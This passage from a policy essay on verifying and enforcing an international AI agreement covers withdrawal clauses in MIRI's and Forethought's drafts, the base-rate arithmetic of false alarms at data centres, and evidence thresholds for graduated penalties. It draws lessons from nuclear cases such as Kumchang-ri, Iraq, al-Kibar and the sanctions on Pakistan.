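Members of an AI agreement would have less time to sort this out. In the invented timeline, if a member expels inspectors from a declared cluster on the day it starts a forbidden training run, the others have a margin of two months. A month spent arguing about whether the refusal was justified would use up half of it. MIRI's draft agreement allows only 24 hours to open a suspected site, but members could not tell from a missed deadline alone why the state missed it. They therefore need a first response, such as halting chip deliveries, that they can start without knowing the motive and reverse if the state lets inspectors back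 in.

The parties should also decide in advance how much access inspectors must lose before it counts as a refusal. Iran abandoned its nuclear obligations in steps over five years, and no single step before 2025 looked like a final break.

### Exit terms in two AI drafts

The withdrawal article in MIRI's draft borrows the language of "extraordinary events" and "supreme interests" from earlier treaties, but its conditions are much stricter. A member must give 12 months' notice and, during that year, help the others ensure that it cannot build dangerous AI after it leaves. Its advanced chipmaking equipment and all its clusters above the draft's reporting limit must be moved abroad to a place the governing council approves or made permanently unusable. After withdrawal, the other members may still use force against it if they have credible evidence that it is working towards superintelligence.

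Scher and colleagues note that the Chemical Weapons Convention requires 90 days' notice of withdrawal and the Outer Space Treaty one year, and that the withdrawal conditions in their own draft go beyond any they could readily find in past treaties. Leaving would not, in effect, free a state to build superintelligence, because the draft allows force against non-members too. This protects the remaining members far better than the notice period alone.

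The weak point is compliance, because a government that wants to leave in order to build superintelligence is the least likely to give up its chips. The article also sets no deadlines within the year, so a defector could promise to remove its hardware in the final month and train on it until then. In the invented timeline, a training run that starts when notice is given leads to a decisive advantage in ten months.

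An early deadline for disabling chips would help a great deal. If a departing state had to disable 90 percent of its chips in the first month, its final six months of work would take about three years, based on the AI Futures Project's estimate of a sixfold slowdown. Missing that deadline would also be a clear violation long before the year was over.

Scher and colleagues list several ways to avoid relying on the departing state's cooperation, although their draft does not include them. The United States and China could install kill switches in each other's clusters, or members could put important hardware in third countries. Chips could also need regular approval from several members to keep working. If each approval lasted a month, a state that gave notice when its system could already do AI research would lose the use of its chips four months later, after three months of debate and one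 month of waiting for the approval to expire. The margin would be two months instead of minus two. This works only if the locks are secure and the state has no hidden unlocked chips.

The same conditions could discourage states from joining, especially those with the most to surrender. The United States, where most AI chips are, would have to ship them abroad or destroy them before it could leave. Scher and colleagues expect a coalition led by the United States and China to draw in most other countries. If outsiders really face the same ban and threat of force, strict exit terms make joining only slightly less attractive, but they give countries that doubt this a good reason to stay out.

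Forethought's draft treaty for a joint project has no withdrawal article. It is meant as an interim arrangement, to be followed by a permanent one within five years of AGI or in 2045, whichever comes first. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state can withdraw from a treaty with no exit clause only if the parties intended to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies it, and the state must give at least 12 months' notice. If a member tried to leave, the parties would probably argue about whether this rule allowed it, at a time when a dispute would be especially damaging.

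The rest of the draft suggests that a member that left honestly would face mild consequences. It would lose its vote and a member's right to buy the best chips. If it kept to the training limit, it could presumably become a non-member in good standing and keep some of the benefits.

The draft does not settle who would control a project data centre on the departing state's territory, or whether the state would get its investment back. The split model weights offer some protection, since one founder that left with its own share could not unlock the model, while the other eight still could.

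### What exactly to punish

Members of a joint project could punish a state for giving notice of withdrawal, for leaving with the project's assets, or for refusing an inspection as it leaves.

Penalizing a member just for giving notice of withdrawal makes joining less attractive and encourages defectors to hide their plans. The penalty would do less harm if secret defection were almost certain to fail, because defectors would then have little to gain by hiding. But members would then already have a strong deterrent and would hardly need the penalty.

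Punishing a state that leaves with project assets is easier to justify. No single member owns the chips, data centres and model weights that the members paid for together, and an honest state can return them without losing anything of its own. This rule is close to the French proposal and to Resolution 1887. North Korea's case shows its limits. The country's main reactor was a copy of a British one with a published design. Bunn and Rhinelander add that the uranium probably came mostly from North Korea's own mines, so it is unclear what it would have had to return. A member that makes its own chips, or buys them outside the project, would be in a similar position, and no member can return what its researchers have learned.

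Under the third rule, a state may leave as long as it first lets inspectors confirm that it has kept its promises. A panel of former ministers and presidents appointed by the UN secretary-general similarly proposed that notice of withdrawal from the NPT should prompt immediate verification of the state's compliance. An honest state would find this a nuisance. If inspection lowers its payoff by 5 in the earlier example, a 30 percent chance of leaving lowers the expected value of joining by 1.5, compared with 18 under a penalty for notice. A defector with a secret cluster has to either risk discovery or refuse inspection, which triggers the penalty.

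An exit inspection shows only what a country has done so far. On the invented numbers, a country with no large clusters would still need 26 months after leaving to order chips and reach a decisive advantage. But a country with large declared clusters could pass the inspection, send the inspectors home and start training the next day, which would leave the others no margin on the same numbers.

The inspection rule therefore needs to continue after membership ends, at least for clusters above an agreed size. Goldschmidt's safeguards for individual nuclear facilities are the closest model. A departing state would give up its vote and its share of the profits, return the project's property, and keep its own chips, which would stay under monitoring. The penalty would apply if it refused. This is less drastic than MIRI's demand that the state surrender or destroy those chips, and would catch a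 defector at about the time it began to misuse them.

Of these options, this combination seems the most likely to encourage countries to join while still deterring defection. The countries with the most chips would have to accept a lot, and some may feel that they haven't really left the treaty if its inspectors stay. The United States would have the most clusters to keep open to inspectors. Under Forethought's voting rules, it could also veto the penalty for closing them, unless the treaty made that penalty automatic.

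## False alarms and how strong the evidence must be

Members of a joint project have to judge how likely an alarm is to be real before they punish anyone. That likelihood depends as much on how many innocent sites there are for each guilty one as on how good the detector is.

### Why most alarms are false when violations are rare

Suppose inspectors screen 1,000 sites, two of which are secret AGI projects. The screening flags 90 percent of secret projects and wrongly flags 2 percent of innocent sites. On average, it flags 1.8 of the two secret projects and about 20 of the 998 innocent sites, so about 8 percent of the roughly 22 alarms are real.

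Now suppose inspectors visit every flagged site, where they recognise 95 percent of violations and wrongly condemn 1 percent of innocent sites. About 1.7 real alarms and 0.2 false ones remain, so about 90 percent of sites that fail both checks are violations. The visits add some delay and reduce the share of violations caught from 90 percent to 86 percent.

The results change a lot with the number of sites and violations, even if the checks stay the same:

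| Sites | Violations | Alarms from screening | Share real | Share real after the visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 20 | 38 | 48% | 99% |
| 1,000 | 2 | 22 | 8% | 90% |
| 30,000 | 2 | 602 | 0.3% | 22% |

The last row shows roughly what inspectors would face if they lowered the reporting limit to 0.1 MW, assuming there are 30,000 data centres, the earlier upper estimate. Even after two good checks, they would have nearly four false alarms for every real one.

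The same calculation is easier with odds. In the first example, the odds that a site is guilty start at 1 to 499. An alarm is 45 times as likely at a guilty site as at an innocent one (90 percent against 2 percent), so it raises the odds to about 1 to 11. A failed visit is 95 times as likely at a guilty site, so it raises them to about 8.6 to 1. The same method works for any evidence, given an estimate of how much more often it turns up when a state is cheating than when it is not.

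This multiplication works only if the two checks make different mistakes. If a satellite analyst flags a building for its cooling equipment and an aircraft then photographs the same equipment, the second picture adds little. If the second check cleared only half of the innocent sites the first one flagged, ten false alarms would remain, and only about 15 percent of the remaining alarms would be real.

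Some of the signs are also very common. *How to Catch a GPU* notes that 43 percent of American commercial buildings have the kind of packaged air-conditioning units that could cool 100 H100-equivalents. Cryptocurrency mines can resemble larger sites, since some have capacities up to 500 MW.

### What ordinary data-centre growth looks like

Innocent AI projects are even harder to tell apart from defection, because they use the same chips. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) gives an example in which the United States sees China stockpiling high-end chips and concludes that it is surging ahead, when China is actually preparing a nationwide cloud computing service. The essay critiques Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, a proposal by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang under which states would sabotage any rival that tried to dominate AI. A mistake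 under that plan could start a war, and the same mistake could also set off an embargo.

The essay also warns of missed violations. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials by releasing R1, a model that had cost much less and needed much less infrastructure than its American competitors. The essay therefore argues that governments should watch algorithms, talent and energy as well as chips and data centres.

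Watching more signs helps only if the members do not treat each one as an alarm. Suppose they watch five independent signs, each of which appears in 60 percent of defections and 2 percent of innocent cases. If one sign is enough to raise an alarm, they catch 99 percent of defections but flag nearly 10 percent of innocent cases. If they require two signs, they still catch 91 percent of defections and flag only 0.4 percent of innocent cases. Real signs are rarely independent, since a cloud company that buys more chips will also hire more engineers and use more power, but requiring two is still better.

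Growth by itself is a poor sign of defection because the whole industry is growing. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* describes a commercial site in Nebraska with about 199,000 H100-equivalents in September 2026, which Epoch AI projects will reach 904,000 by the third quarter of 2028. The site would have about 4.5 times as much computing power after two years, but its electrical power for computing would rise by only two-thirds because newer chips do more work per watt. If a member's declared site grew like this inside a joint project, nobody could tell from the growth whether the member was keeping up with customers or preparing to defect.

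Delays and false announcements are common too. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* says that most data centres take 18 to 30 months from concept to commissioning. It followed one in Ajman, United Arab Emirates, which the builder promised in October 2024 to have running by the third quarter of 2025. In April 2025 the builder announced that the steel structures were complete. Satellite pictures from that month show unfinished foundations, and by then the builder had moved completion of the first phase to December 2026. A treaty inspector who found such a gap between a declaration and the pictures might suspect fraud, although marketing is the likely explanation.

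Even a deliberate violation may have nothing to do with AGI. FAS also describes xAI's Colossus data centre in Memphis, which had been offered permits for 15 temporary gas turbines, but aerial photographs showed 35 in April 2025. The company was breaking a local rule, apparently to get power sooner, and began removing the extra turbines after residents complained. Some members' companies will break an AI agreement's reporting rules for similar reasons.

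Analysts may also be unable to tell who is using a building. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes Epoch AI acknowledging that even a perfect analysis of a site can leave this open. Satellite images therefore can't show the innocent explanation for most alarms, which is in contracts and computer logs.

### How likely a violation has to be

The members can calculate how much certainty they need from the costs of the two possible mistakes. Let *q* be the probability that the accused state is defecting, *F* the cost of punishing an innocent state, and *M* the cost of missing a violation. Punishing has an expected cost of (1 − *q*)*F*, and doing nothing has an expected cost of *qM*. Punishment is the better choice if *qM* is larger than (1 − *q*)*F*, which rearranges to:

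*q* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

If punishing an innocent country is as bad as failing to punish a guilty one, the threshold for punishment is a 50 percent chance of guilt. Civil courts in common-law countries use about this standard when they ask whether a claim is more likely true than not. Lando (2002), in *When is the Preponderance of the Evidence Standard Optimal?*, shows that this standard is best only under idealised conditions, including that sanctions cause society no loss. An embargo fails that condition because it also hurts the countries that impose it.

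With AGI, many people would put *M* far above *F*. If missing a violation is 11 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is about 8 percent, and the members should punish every site that fails the first screening, although 20 of the 22 are innocent. If it is 500 times as bad, the threshold falls below 0.2 percent. Since 0.2 percent of the 1,000 sites are in violation, the members should, under the formula, punish all 1,000 without any evidence.

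This conclusion is absurd, and the mistake is in the inputs. A false alarm may do much more harm than the loss of trade in an embargo, because a wrongly punished state may leave the agreement, which may then collapse. Suppose a false alarm has a one in ten chance of ending the agreement, and ending it is as bad as missing a violation. Then *F*, the harm from a false alarm, is at least a tenth of *M*, the harm from a missed violation, and the threshold cannot fall below about 9 percent however large *M* is.

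The formula also treats inaction as the only alternative to punishment. Usually the members can investigate further and punish later, and the only drawback of waiting is a higher risk of acting too late. They should therefore compare the embargo with an inspection as well as with inaction.

Each possible response has its own threshold. For illustration, let the harm from an unanswered defection be 1,000:

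| Response | Cost if the state is innocent | Harm prevented if it is defecting | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection | 1 | 500 | 0.2% |
| Pause in chip deliveries | 20 | 300 | 6% |
| Full embargo | 200 | 800 | 20% |

On these numbers, an alarm that is 8 percent likely to be real justifies an inspection and a pause in chip deliveries, but not an embargo. If the site then fails the inspection and the probability rises to 90 percent, an embargo is easy to justify. If an embargo were the only penalty, members would have to either ignore the first alarm or punish about 11 innocent sites for every guilty one. This is the main reason to prefer a mild first response to a single severe penalty. Rasmusen (1995) makes a related assumption in a model of courts, where a heavier penalty makes a false conviction more harmful and care in reaching the verdict more valuable.

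Early triggers cause more false alarms, but they partly make up for this by leaving more time for an inspection. In the invented timeline, an embargo tied to the start of construction has a margin of 12 months, so the members could spend three months on an inspection and still have nine left. An embargo tied to power-on has a margin of two months, which is too short for the same inspection.

But members will not agree on *F* and *M*. A country whose economy depends on selling chips has a lot to lose from a mistaken embargo, while one that is far behind in AI may fear a missed violation more. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) draws on Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification to argue that experts can measure error rates, but only politicians can decide how much remaining risk to accept. Opponents of an agreement can exploit this by treating every conceivable way of cheating as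 proof that the agreement is unverifiable, and by demanding a standard that no inspector could meet.

### How punishing the innocent weakens deterrence

False alarms also change the calculation of a government that is deciding whether to defect. In the earlier condition for deterrence, a state that kept the rules received *W* for certain. If there is a probability *f* that the others punish it anyway, compliance is worth only *W* − *fC* on average, and the chance of timely punishment for a defector has to satisfy:

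*p* ≥ (*V* − *W* + *fC*) / (*V* + *C*)

With the same illustrative values (*V* = 100, *W* = 20, *C* = 60), a 10 percent chance of wrongful punishment raises the required *p* from 0.5 to about 0.54. If the wrongly punished member also loses the benefits of membership while the penalty lasts, the required *p* rises to 0.55.

The idea comes from the economics of law. Ivan Png modelled both kinds of judicial error in *Optimal Subsidies and Damages in the Presence of Judicial Error* (1986). As *Judicial Errors and Crime Deterrence* explains, acquitting the guilty makes crime more attractive, and convicting the innocent makes obeying the law less attractive. In the standard theory, the two errors weaken deterrence equally. In the example above, false alarms weaken it less, because a defector punished in time suffers the penalty and also loses the prize, while an innocent state suffers only the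 penalty. One extra percentage point of false alarms therefore weakens deterrence as much as catching defectors about 0.4 points less often.

Rizzolli and Stanca (2012) give reasons to expect false alarms to do more damage than the standard theory predicts. People who dislike risk, or who feel losses more strongly than gains, mind a wrongful punishment more than the theory assumes. Wrongful punishments also make other people's cases a less reliable guide to what the law forbids. It is uncertain whether governments behave like this, but a leader who has to explain an undeserved embargo to voters may well dislike it more than the lost trade alone would suggest.

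Mistaken punishment does little to weaken deterrence when it would happen whatever the accused did. A person who might be convicted of a stranger's robbery runs that risk whether or not he robs a bank himself, so it gives him little reason to rob one. The typical false alarm in an AI agreement is different, because inspectors mistake something the state lawfully built for a violation, and the state's restraint fails to protect it.

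In the example, false alarms have little direct effect on deterrence. The early trigger described earlier gave defectors a 60 percent chance of timely punishment, which would be enough to deter them unless *f* exceeded a quarter. The effect on membership is more serious. Belonging to the project is worth 20 − 60*f*, or 14 when *f* is 0.1. If the members caught only one defector in ten, they would have to raise the penalty to 700, and a false-alarm rate of 3 percent would then give membership a negative value. If innocent members faced the same 10 percent risk of punishment as defectors, no penalty would deter defection, because a state could not reduce its risk by obeying.

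Members with many sites face the greatest risk of a wrongful condemnation. In the first example, an innocent site has a 0.02 percent chance of being condemned after both checks. A country with 100 such sites has a 2 percent chance of at least one wrongful condemnation per round of screening. If inspectors repeated the screening every month and their errors were independent each time, that chance would rise to 21 percent over a year. In practice the errors would overlap, because inspectors can easily clear a building they have cleared before.

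Compensation can repair some of the damage. Fon and Schäfer (2007), in *State Liability for Wrongful Conviction*, find that compensating wrongly convicted people lowers crime, because it makes obeying the law more attractive again. If the members refunded 80 percent of an innocent state's losses, the required *p* in the example would fall from 0.54 to 0.51. But Fon and Schäfer also warn that liability may distort judges' behaviour. Members who would have to pay for a mistake might likewise be slower to punish a real defector.

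### Two false alarms and a late discovery

Nuclear history has examples of both mistakes. In the late 1990s American officials suspected that North Korea was hiding a reactor or a plutonium plant in tunnels at Kumchang-ri, in breach of the 1994 Agreed Framework. Their evidence, according to NTI's *Geumchang-ri Underground Facility*, included satellite pictures of tunnels, pipelines and dams that could have formed a cooling system, and a volume of excavated soil that suggested a space large enough for a reactor. The military crew that had built the country's main nuclear complex at Yongbyon was also working there. FAS's *Kumchangni* reports that in October 1998 a South Korean opposition politician claimed the site would eventually produce enough plutonium for eight to ten weapons a year.

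North Korea then acted as if it had something to hide. The Los Angeles Times' *N. Korea Bars U.S. Access to Suspected Nuclear Site* reported that in November it refused access on terms the United States would accept. North Korea also asked for $300 million to let inspectors in. In March 1999 it agreed to a visit without the payment, and fourteen Americans spent three days at the site in May. Their report, reprinted in Disarmament Diplomacy's *US Verdict on North Korean Facility* (1999), describes tunnels that were almost all bare rock, with no sign that anyone had ever installed equipment. They found no reactor or reprocessing plant, and judged the site unsuitable for the kind of reactor North Korea had built before. The tunnels were still empty on a second visit a year later.

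Before the visit, at least one expert, Quinones, had pointed out in *North Korea's Underground Construction* that the country put all sorts of facilities underground, and had urged the United States to inspect before drawing conclusions. A huge new tunnel in North Korea was therefore weak evidence of a secret programme, though it would have been strong evidence in a country with few tunnels.

The inspection was cheap compared with a conflict, but North Korea received 600,000 tons of food after it, worth about $300 million by NTI's account. The Arms Control Association notes, however, that the United States insisted its food aid was purely humanitarian. Inspectors got access about six months after North Korea refused it in November. Members of an AI agreement could accept such a delay if they had spotted a site at the start of construction, but not if they had noticed it only when the chips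 powered on. The visit also couldn't rule out future use, since the American report said that North Korea could still convert the tunnels with substantial modifications.

The false alarm over Iraq's weapons of mass destruction ended in war. According to Coe and Vaynman's *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2019), investigators later found that Iraq had no such weapons and had suspended its programmes by 1996, although it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. American intelligence agencies had concluded the opposite in 2002, almost entirely by presumption. The lack of direct evidence did not surprise them because Iraq had hidden its weapons well in the past.

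An alarm is very hard to clear when the accuser assumes that the suspect is good at hiding. Suppose an agency is 80 percent sure that a state has hidden weapons, and thinks a search would find them 70 percent of the time. An empty search should lower its confidence to 55 percent, and a second, independent empty search should lower it to about 26 percent. But if the agency thinks a search would find hidden weapons only 10 percent of the time, the first empty search lowers its confidence only to 78 percent. If the members of an AI agreement never say in advance how likely an inspection is to find a violation, they can discount every clean result.

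Inspectors returned to Iraq on 27 November 2002. By 7 March 2003, the IAEA had made 218 inspections at 141 sites and found no sign of a revived nuclear programme, according to the record of that day's Security Council meeting (United Nations, 2003). It also found no indication that Iraq had tried to import aluminium tubes for enriching uranium, as the United States had alleged. Hans Blix, who led the search for chemical and biological weapons and missiles, told the Council that verification would take "not years, nor weeks, but months".

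UN News' *IAEA chief* (2003) reports that the IAEA's director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, had also asked in January for a few more months to provide credible assurance. The IAEA (2003) reported that the inspectors' work stopped on 17 March, and the invasion began three days later. In the terms of the worked example, the United States and its allies acted on the first alarm while the second check was still under way and had so far found nothing to confirm it.

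The case against waiting was that Iraq had broken some rules and had begun to cooperate more fully only in late January. Inspectors were destroying missiles that exceeded the permitted range, and Colin Powell, the American secretary of state, argued that Iraq was cooperating because of the large army on its border. The army could not stay there indefinitely, and each month of inspection used up some of that time. This was a reason to set a deadline for the second check, and Blix had estimated how long the check would take.

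Syria's undeclared reactor at al-Kibar shows the opposite problem, because American officials were slow to recognise it. According to *Background Briefing with Senior U.S. Officials on Syria's Covert Nuclear Reactor* (2008), construction probably began in 2001. By 2003 the officials thought that North Korean specialists were helping Syria with something nuclear, and in 2005 they learned that the project was in the country's east. Satellite pictures then revealed a large building near the Euphrates, but its exterior was already finished, and it had no visible cooling system, large power supply or ventilation. Syria had added thin walls and a false roof to hide the shape of a North Korean reactor.

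The officials became sure only in spring 2007, when they obtained dozens of photographs taken on the ground, some inside the building. The reactor could have started up as early as August, although weeks or months of testing were likely. The Israeli strike came on 6 September. An embargo that took eight months to start hurting Syria would not have done so before the reactor was ready, but it might have done so before Syria had a bomb. Syria would still have had to run the reactor and then separate the plutonium, and The Jerusalem Post's *White House statement* reports that Syria had no plant for separating it.

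From above, Kumchang-ri looked more like a nuclear site than al-Kibar did, because it had dams, pipelines and a crew from Yongbyon. In both cases the decisive evidence came from inside. Officials waited for near-certainty about al-Kibar and lost at least a year between finding the building and identifying it. If they had required less evidence for a mild response, they could have asked for a visit as soon as they found a large unexplained building in the region where they expected a nuclear project. The request would have warned Syria, which later spent weeks demolishing and burying the ruins. But quickly removing a reactor from an intact building with satellites overhead is much harder than burying ruins, and a refusal would also have been informative.

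### Why an innocent state may refuse to clear itself

Refusing inspection is evidence of a weapons programme only if innocent states rarely refuse. Iraq had a strong reason to refuse besides hiding weapons. Coe and Vaynman explain that the security office that had concealed Iraq's weapons programmes also protected Saddam Hussein, and that his palaces were large enough to hide weapons work. Any thorough inspection would therefore have revealed how to reach him, at a time when the United States was trying to have him overthrown. The CIA had placed its own people in earlier inspection teams. Senior American officials mostly took his obstruction as proof of hidden weapons.

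How strongly a refused inspection suggests a violation depends on how often innocent states would also refuse. Suppose a site that has failed the first screening has an 8 percent chance of being a violation, and 90 percent of guilty states would refuse a visit. If only 5 percent of innocent states would refuse, a refusal raises the probability of a violation to 61 percent. If 60 percent of innocent states would refuse because the visit would expose other secrets, a refusal raises it to only 12 percent. The members can therefore make refusals much stronger evidence by designing inspections that an innocent state has little reason to fear.

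Coe and Vaynman treat this as the main obstacle to arms control generally. In their model, an agreement needs enough transparency to make cheating risky, but not so much that the inspecting state learns how to win a war and prefers to start one. If no level of transparency meets both conditions, the states don't reach an agreement. A state may want to hide its weaknesses as well as its strengths. Between the world wars, Britain's navy opposed inspections of its stores because some were dangerously low and it relied on other countries not knowing.

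Coe and Vaynman's model assumes that monitoring sometimes misses a violation but never produces a false alarm. False alarms make the problem worse, because inspectors then also need enough access to clear states that have complied. Some scholars doubt that any amount of access could have proved that Iraq had no weapons programme. Coe and Vaynman reply that inspectors could in principle have watched every possible site continuously, for much less than the war cost, if such access had not endangered the regime.

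Daley applies the argument to AI, using the test case of an agreement between the United States and China to declare large training runs in advance. This would give each side warning of the other's progress without limiting that progress. To check a declaration, inspectors might need to know how many chips a site has, how they are connected and what they are running. The inspectors could also learn how fast the country can mobilise its computing power, which sites do military work and how its best laboratory trains models. Governments would also have to consider what future AI could infer from the stored data.

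He expects a vicious circle. A government that fears spying restricts access, which leaves more doubt about its compliance. Its rivals then demand more access, which increases the fear of spying. Better monitoring technology can make agreement harder if it reveals secrets faster than it removes doubts. The superpowers had a similar problem in 1963, when they could not agree on how many yearly inspections would be enough to tell underground nuclear tests from earthquakes.

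Inspections can expose fewer secrets if they measure less. In the talks that led to the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, the United States first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then decided it could not accept them itself. It later proposed giving inspectors access to a single missile factory, where a sensor would show whether a missile leaving the site was a banned type without revealing the design of other missiles. Coe and Vaynman credit such changes with making the treaty possible, even though the Americans knew the Soviet Union could still hide some violations.

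An equivalent for AI would confirm that a cluster had stayed within its limit without revealing anything about the model. Daley wants inspected states to have a way to check what inspectors collect and keep, but says it is still conjecture whether this can work against a determined government. He also assumes that neither side expects a small lead to become permanent. A country that expects a lead to be decisive has little reason to warn its rivals.

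For now, checking some alarms puts members' secrets at much less risk than checking others. Inspectors can confirm that a declared building exists, or count the chips missing from a shipment, without seeing any software. Investigating how a state is using its declared chips requires the most revealing inspections. The states with the most data centres would come under this suspicion most often, and they also have the most secrets to protect.

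## From alarm to penalty

Even a well-founded alarm deters nobody if the other members then do nothing. In January 1961, when negotiators were arguing about how to detect secret nuclear tests, Fred Iklé, an American strategist who later ran the US government's arms control agency, asked in *Foreign Affairs* what would happen after detection. A government that expects to discourage, dodge or absorb the response may cheat even if it is sure others will notice. Iklé had already argued in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (Ikle, 1960) that the risk of detection deters a government only if it fears that the consequences will outweigh its gains.

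*Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"* (Roberts, 2001) summarises Iklé's own answer. Iklé expected little from world opinion, because people soon forget violations, and thought that economic sanctions would impress cautious violators more than adventurous ones. He also distinguished restorative military measures from punitive ones. A restorative measure, such as resuming tests, only puts the injured country back where it would have been without the agreement. A punitive measure, such as a lasting military build-up, leaves the violator worse off than before. Iklé thought that if the victims only restore the balance, a violator can hope to gain from cheating without risking a loss.

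In the earlier formula for deterrence, suppose again that a successful defection is worth 100 to a government and membership is worth 20. If the others' response only restores the government to its position before the project, worth 10, they need an 89 percent chance of responding in time to deter it. If they instead impose a penalty that leaves it with −60, they need a 50 percent chance. Restoration deters well only if governments are much worse off without the agreement than with it, as Gan's model assumes.

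Punishing early is safer for the punishers but harder to justify. The evidence may consist of only one building and some invoices, and the danger is a year or two away, while an embargo costs exporters money immediately. Roberts adds that governments that do not feel threatened rarely help. Middle Eastern states, for example, took little interest in North Korea's nuclear violations, and East Asian states took little in Iraq's. According to Roberts, some governments also find it more convenient to dispute American evidence than to act on it.

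### Four American triggers for Pakistan

The United States tried early and late triggers on the same country, which makes Pakistan a useful comparison.

| Trigger | Forbidden step | Penalty | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symington Amendment | Importing enrichment technology without full inspections | Aid cut in 1979, restored after a waiver in 1981 | Pakistan kept building its enrichment plant |
| Reagan's letter of 1984 | Enriching uranium above 5 percent | None | Pakistan went past the limit |
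| Pressler Amendment | Possessing a nuclear device | Aid cut in 1990 | Pakistan kept its bomb programme but reportedly stopped making weapons-grade uranium for some years |
| Glenn Amendment | Testing a nuclear device | Sanctions in 1998, lifted by 2001 | Pakistan tested anyway and kept its weapons |

The earliest trigger worked well at first. According to the National Security Archive's *The United States and Pakistan's Quest for the Bomb*, American officials knew by November 1978 that Pakistan was buying technology for a centrifuge plant. In January 1979 intelligence analysts expected it to test a uranium bomb in 1983 or, more likely, 1984. President Carter cut off aid that April, four or five years before the expected test. But in December Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan, and the United States needed Pakistan's help to arm the resistance. Congress allowed the cutoff to be waived in 1981,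 and a six-year aid package worth $3.2 billion followed.

Documents published by the National Security Archive show that President Reagan then set his own limits, telling Pakistan's ruler, Zia ul-Haq, not to assemble or test a nuclear device, pass on the technology, violate international safeguards or reprocess fuel without inspection. The Wilson Center's *New Documents Spotlight Reagan-era Tensions over Pakistani Nuclear Program* reports that in December 1982 Secretary of State George Shultz warned Reagan of "overwhelming evidence" that Zia was breaking his assurances. Yet Shultz and others argued that refusing to supply advanced radar for Pakistan's F-16 fighters would make Zia less cooperative about nuclear weapons.

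In 1984 Reagan wrote to Zia asking him to keep uranium enrichment to 5 percent, enough for power reactors but far below weapons grade. Some officials in Washington regarded this as a red line, according to the National Security Archive's *The United States and the Pakistani Bomb, 1984-1985*. But the Pakistani newspaper Business Recorder notes that Reagan did not directly threaten to cut aid in the letter and that Zia did not mention the limit in his reply. MERIP's *Pakistan's Nuclear Fix* (1986) describes press reports, based on American intelligence documents, that Pakistan could by then enrich uranium to 93 percent. In June 1986 the head of the US arms control agency wrote that Zia had "lied to us again", but the aid continued.

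The Pressler Amendment of 1985 required the president to certify every year that Pakistan did not possess a nuclear device. Reagan and then George H. W. Bush did so until 1989, although officials believed by then that Pakistan had probably crossed some of the earlier lines. MERIP's *Pakistan After Reagan* (1988) argued that the Soviet presence in Afghanistan had almost guaranteed American leniency, and correctly predicted closer scrutiny as the war subsided. Soviet troops left in February 1989, and in October 1990 Bush declined to certify.

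The law attached one large penalty to a yes-or-no finding, so officials who wanted to continue the aid had a reason to read the evidence generously. A milder penalty might have made it easier for them to admit what they knew.

The last trigger, a nuclear test, was the clearest because nobody could mistake it for something else. India tested in May 1998, and Pakistan followed two weeks later despite American offers of aid and the near certainty of a penalty. The United States imposed sanctions immediately, but in July Congress exempted farm exports because American wheat growers wanted to keep selling to Pakistan. President George W. Bush lifted the remaining nuclear sanctions in September 2001, when the United States again needed Pakistan's help in Afghanistan.

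The United States therefore enforced the late triggers more firmly than the early ones, even though they could achieve less by then. But this is the case of only one country, and the war in Afghanistan happened to fall between the early and late triggers. If Soviet troops had left in 1981, the import trigger might have stayed in force. The case does show that good detection is not enough if the other parties are unwilling to punish. A member of a joint AGI project could expect similar leniency if it made essential chipmaking equipment or hosted allied bases during a war.

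Early pressure on a building site has succeeded at least once. The National Institute for Public Policy's *Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements* examines Iklé's question through four cases, including a Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. American satellites spotted it under construction in 1983, far inland, where the 1972 treaty on missile defences forbade a radar of that type. The United States made its removal a condition for new arms treaties. The Soviet Union stopped construction in 1987, admitted the violation in 1989 and then dismantled the site. This took years, but the radar was never finished. Its location and direction left little room for an innocent explanation, and the Soviet leadership wanted the new treaties.

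### Sanctions work mostly as threats

A list of sanctioned states omits those that the threat of sanctions deterred, so cases like Pakistan make sanctions look less effective than they are. Miller (2014), in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, tested this idea on a worldwide sample of countries from 1950 to 2000 and new data on American nuclear sanctions. Miller finds that since Congress made the threat credible in the late 1970s, sanctions have failed to stop nuclear weapons programmes already under way but have deterred other states from starting one. States that depend heavily on the United States for trade or protection have the most to lose, so they don't start programmes. Those that do are mostly inward-looking regimes that sanctions can hardly hurt.

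Counting only imposed sanctions can make the policy look much less effective than it is. Suppose 20 governments consider building a bomb and the threat of sanctions deters 15 of them. The other five go ahead, and sanctions stop one of them. The success rate for imposed sanctions is 20 percent, but the policy has prevented 16 of the 20 bombs.

The rule about programmes under way has exceptions. *Hegemony and nuclear proliferation*, Miller's doctoral dissertation with case studies of Pakistan and Taiwan, concludes that a credible threat can halt a nuclear programme if the state depends on the United States and had underestimated the likelihood of sanctions.

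These findings support an early trigger, provided that members announce it before anyone has taken the forbidden step. A state that has secretly ordered 100,000 chips has already accepted some risk of punishment, so it is more like the governments that sanctions failed to stop. Germany or Japan would have a lot to lose from American sanctions, but the findings are less encouraging about deterring the United States and China, which are the most likely to defect and the least dependent on others. Still, the United States relies on Dutch lithography machines, Taiwanese processors and Korean memory, so a joint embargo by those suppliers could hurt even an American project, at least until it had enough chips.

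Miller's results also cover the years when Washington was excusing Pakistan, so one conspicuous waiver did not stop the threat from working on other countries. It is less clear whether the threat can survive changes of government. In a roundtable published by ISSF, a forum for scholars of international security, a reviewer of Miller's later book credits Congress with an active role in the policy but questions whether that can survive partisan polarisation. The reviewer cites President Trump's reversal of the Iran deal as an example of the temptation to abandon a predecessor's commitments.

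### Where to draw the line

A state that threatens punishment also has to choose which step will trigger it. Altman and Miller observe that scholars have written almost nothing about the trade-offs between different nuclear red lines, such as enriching uranium, building a weapon or testing one. They ask what weaknesses in each line a state can exploit to advance its programme while limiting the punishment.

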